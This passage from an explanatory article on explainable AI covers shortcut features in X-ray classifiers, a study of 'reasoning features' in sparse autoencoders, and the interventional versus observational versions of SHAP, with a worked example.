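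If signs in the lungs were just as accurate as the marker, some networks might rely on them instead. The lower overlap would then be a useful warning that the data allow more than one solution. But the data would not show which solution describes the disease.

Data from a third hospital could help, but only if the markers there are not associated with the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may still work in new hospitals, so good results on outside data are not enough to rule them out. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network could use the patients' posture almost anywhere.

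Editing the marker while leaving the rest of the image unchanged tests whether a network uses it, but provides no evidence about the disease. To learn about the world, researchers have to change the feature itself, for example by knocking out a suspected resistance gene.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by choosing those much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features by this measure in each of 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few words associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

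For the remaining features, a language model wrote text that activated them without containing any reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate them. No feature met the study's criteria for representing reasoning. Those criteria are strict, because a feature that responded both to the word "wait" and to a genuine change of mind would fail. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a high rank doesn't establish what a feature represents than that these features are unrelated to reasoning.

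Ma and colleagues didn't compare retrained autoencoders, but their theory suggests why retraining might not reveal the problem. They treat an activation as a cue of strength a in one direction, plus variation of overall strength b spread over D other directions. The penalty λ that keeps most coefficients at zero removes small contributions first. On average, the share of the spread-out part that survives, measured by squared length, is at most

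√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√D / (2b).

If a = b and λ = 0.2b, this limit is 48% for D = 100 and 0.3% for D = 900, while the cue keeps 81% in both cases. Every run with the same penalty would have this preference for cues, so the runs could agree on cues even if reasoning were also present in the activations. The theory covers a simplified autoencoder that already has the right directions, so it is still unclear how much the preference affects overlap in practice.

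### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should describe. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this disagreement by comparing two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values typical given the known ones, so a feature the model ignores can receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses.

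For example, suppose that two features, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.9, and a third, Z, is independent of both. All three follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One model computes X + 0.3Z and the other computes Y + 0.3Z. For an input where all three equal 1, the scores are:

| Model | SHAP version | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + 0.3Z | Interventional | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
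| Y + 0.3Z | Interventional | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| X + 0.3Z | Observational | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Y + 0.3Z | Observational | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

For the same models, the top-2 overlap ratio is 0.5 with the interventional version and 1 with the observational one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on the purpose, and favour the interventional version for explaining a credit model's decisions and the observational version for biological discovery. Others had argued that one version is better in general.

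If explanations should be true to the model, low overlap is a problem only if it comes from noise in the explainer, and high overlap means only that training tends to produce models that use the same features. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, similarly cautions on the review's companion website that different architectures may learn different but valid ways to make a prediction, so high or low agreement does not always reflect the quality of an explanation.

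If explanations should be true to the data, low overlap between equally accurate models is more of a problem. Both lists are supposed to describe the same relationships, so either at least one is probably incomplete or the data can't determine which features belong on the list. Good explanations should then overlap highly, but high overlap isn't enough to show that an explanation is good. In the brain-signal example, even the observational version gives the noise sensor a score of (s − n)/4, which is rarely zero.

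A list of top features can describe both the model and the data correctly and still be wrong about the world. For example, a hospital's marker predicts the diagnosis in the X-rays that the hospital supplied, but it isn't a feature of the disease.
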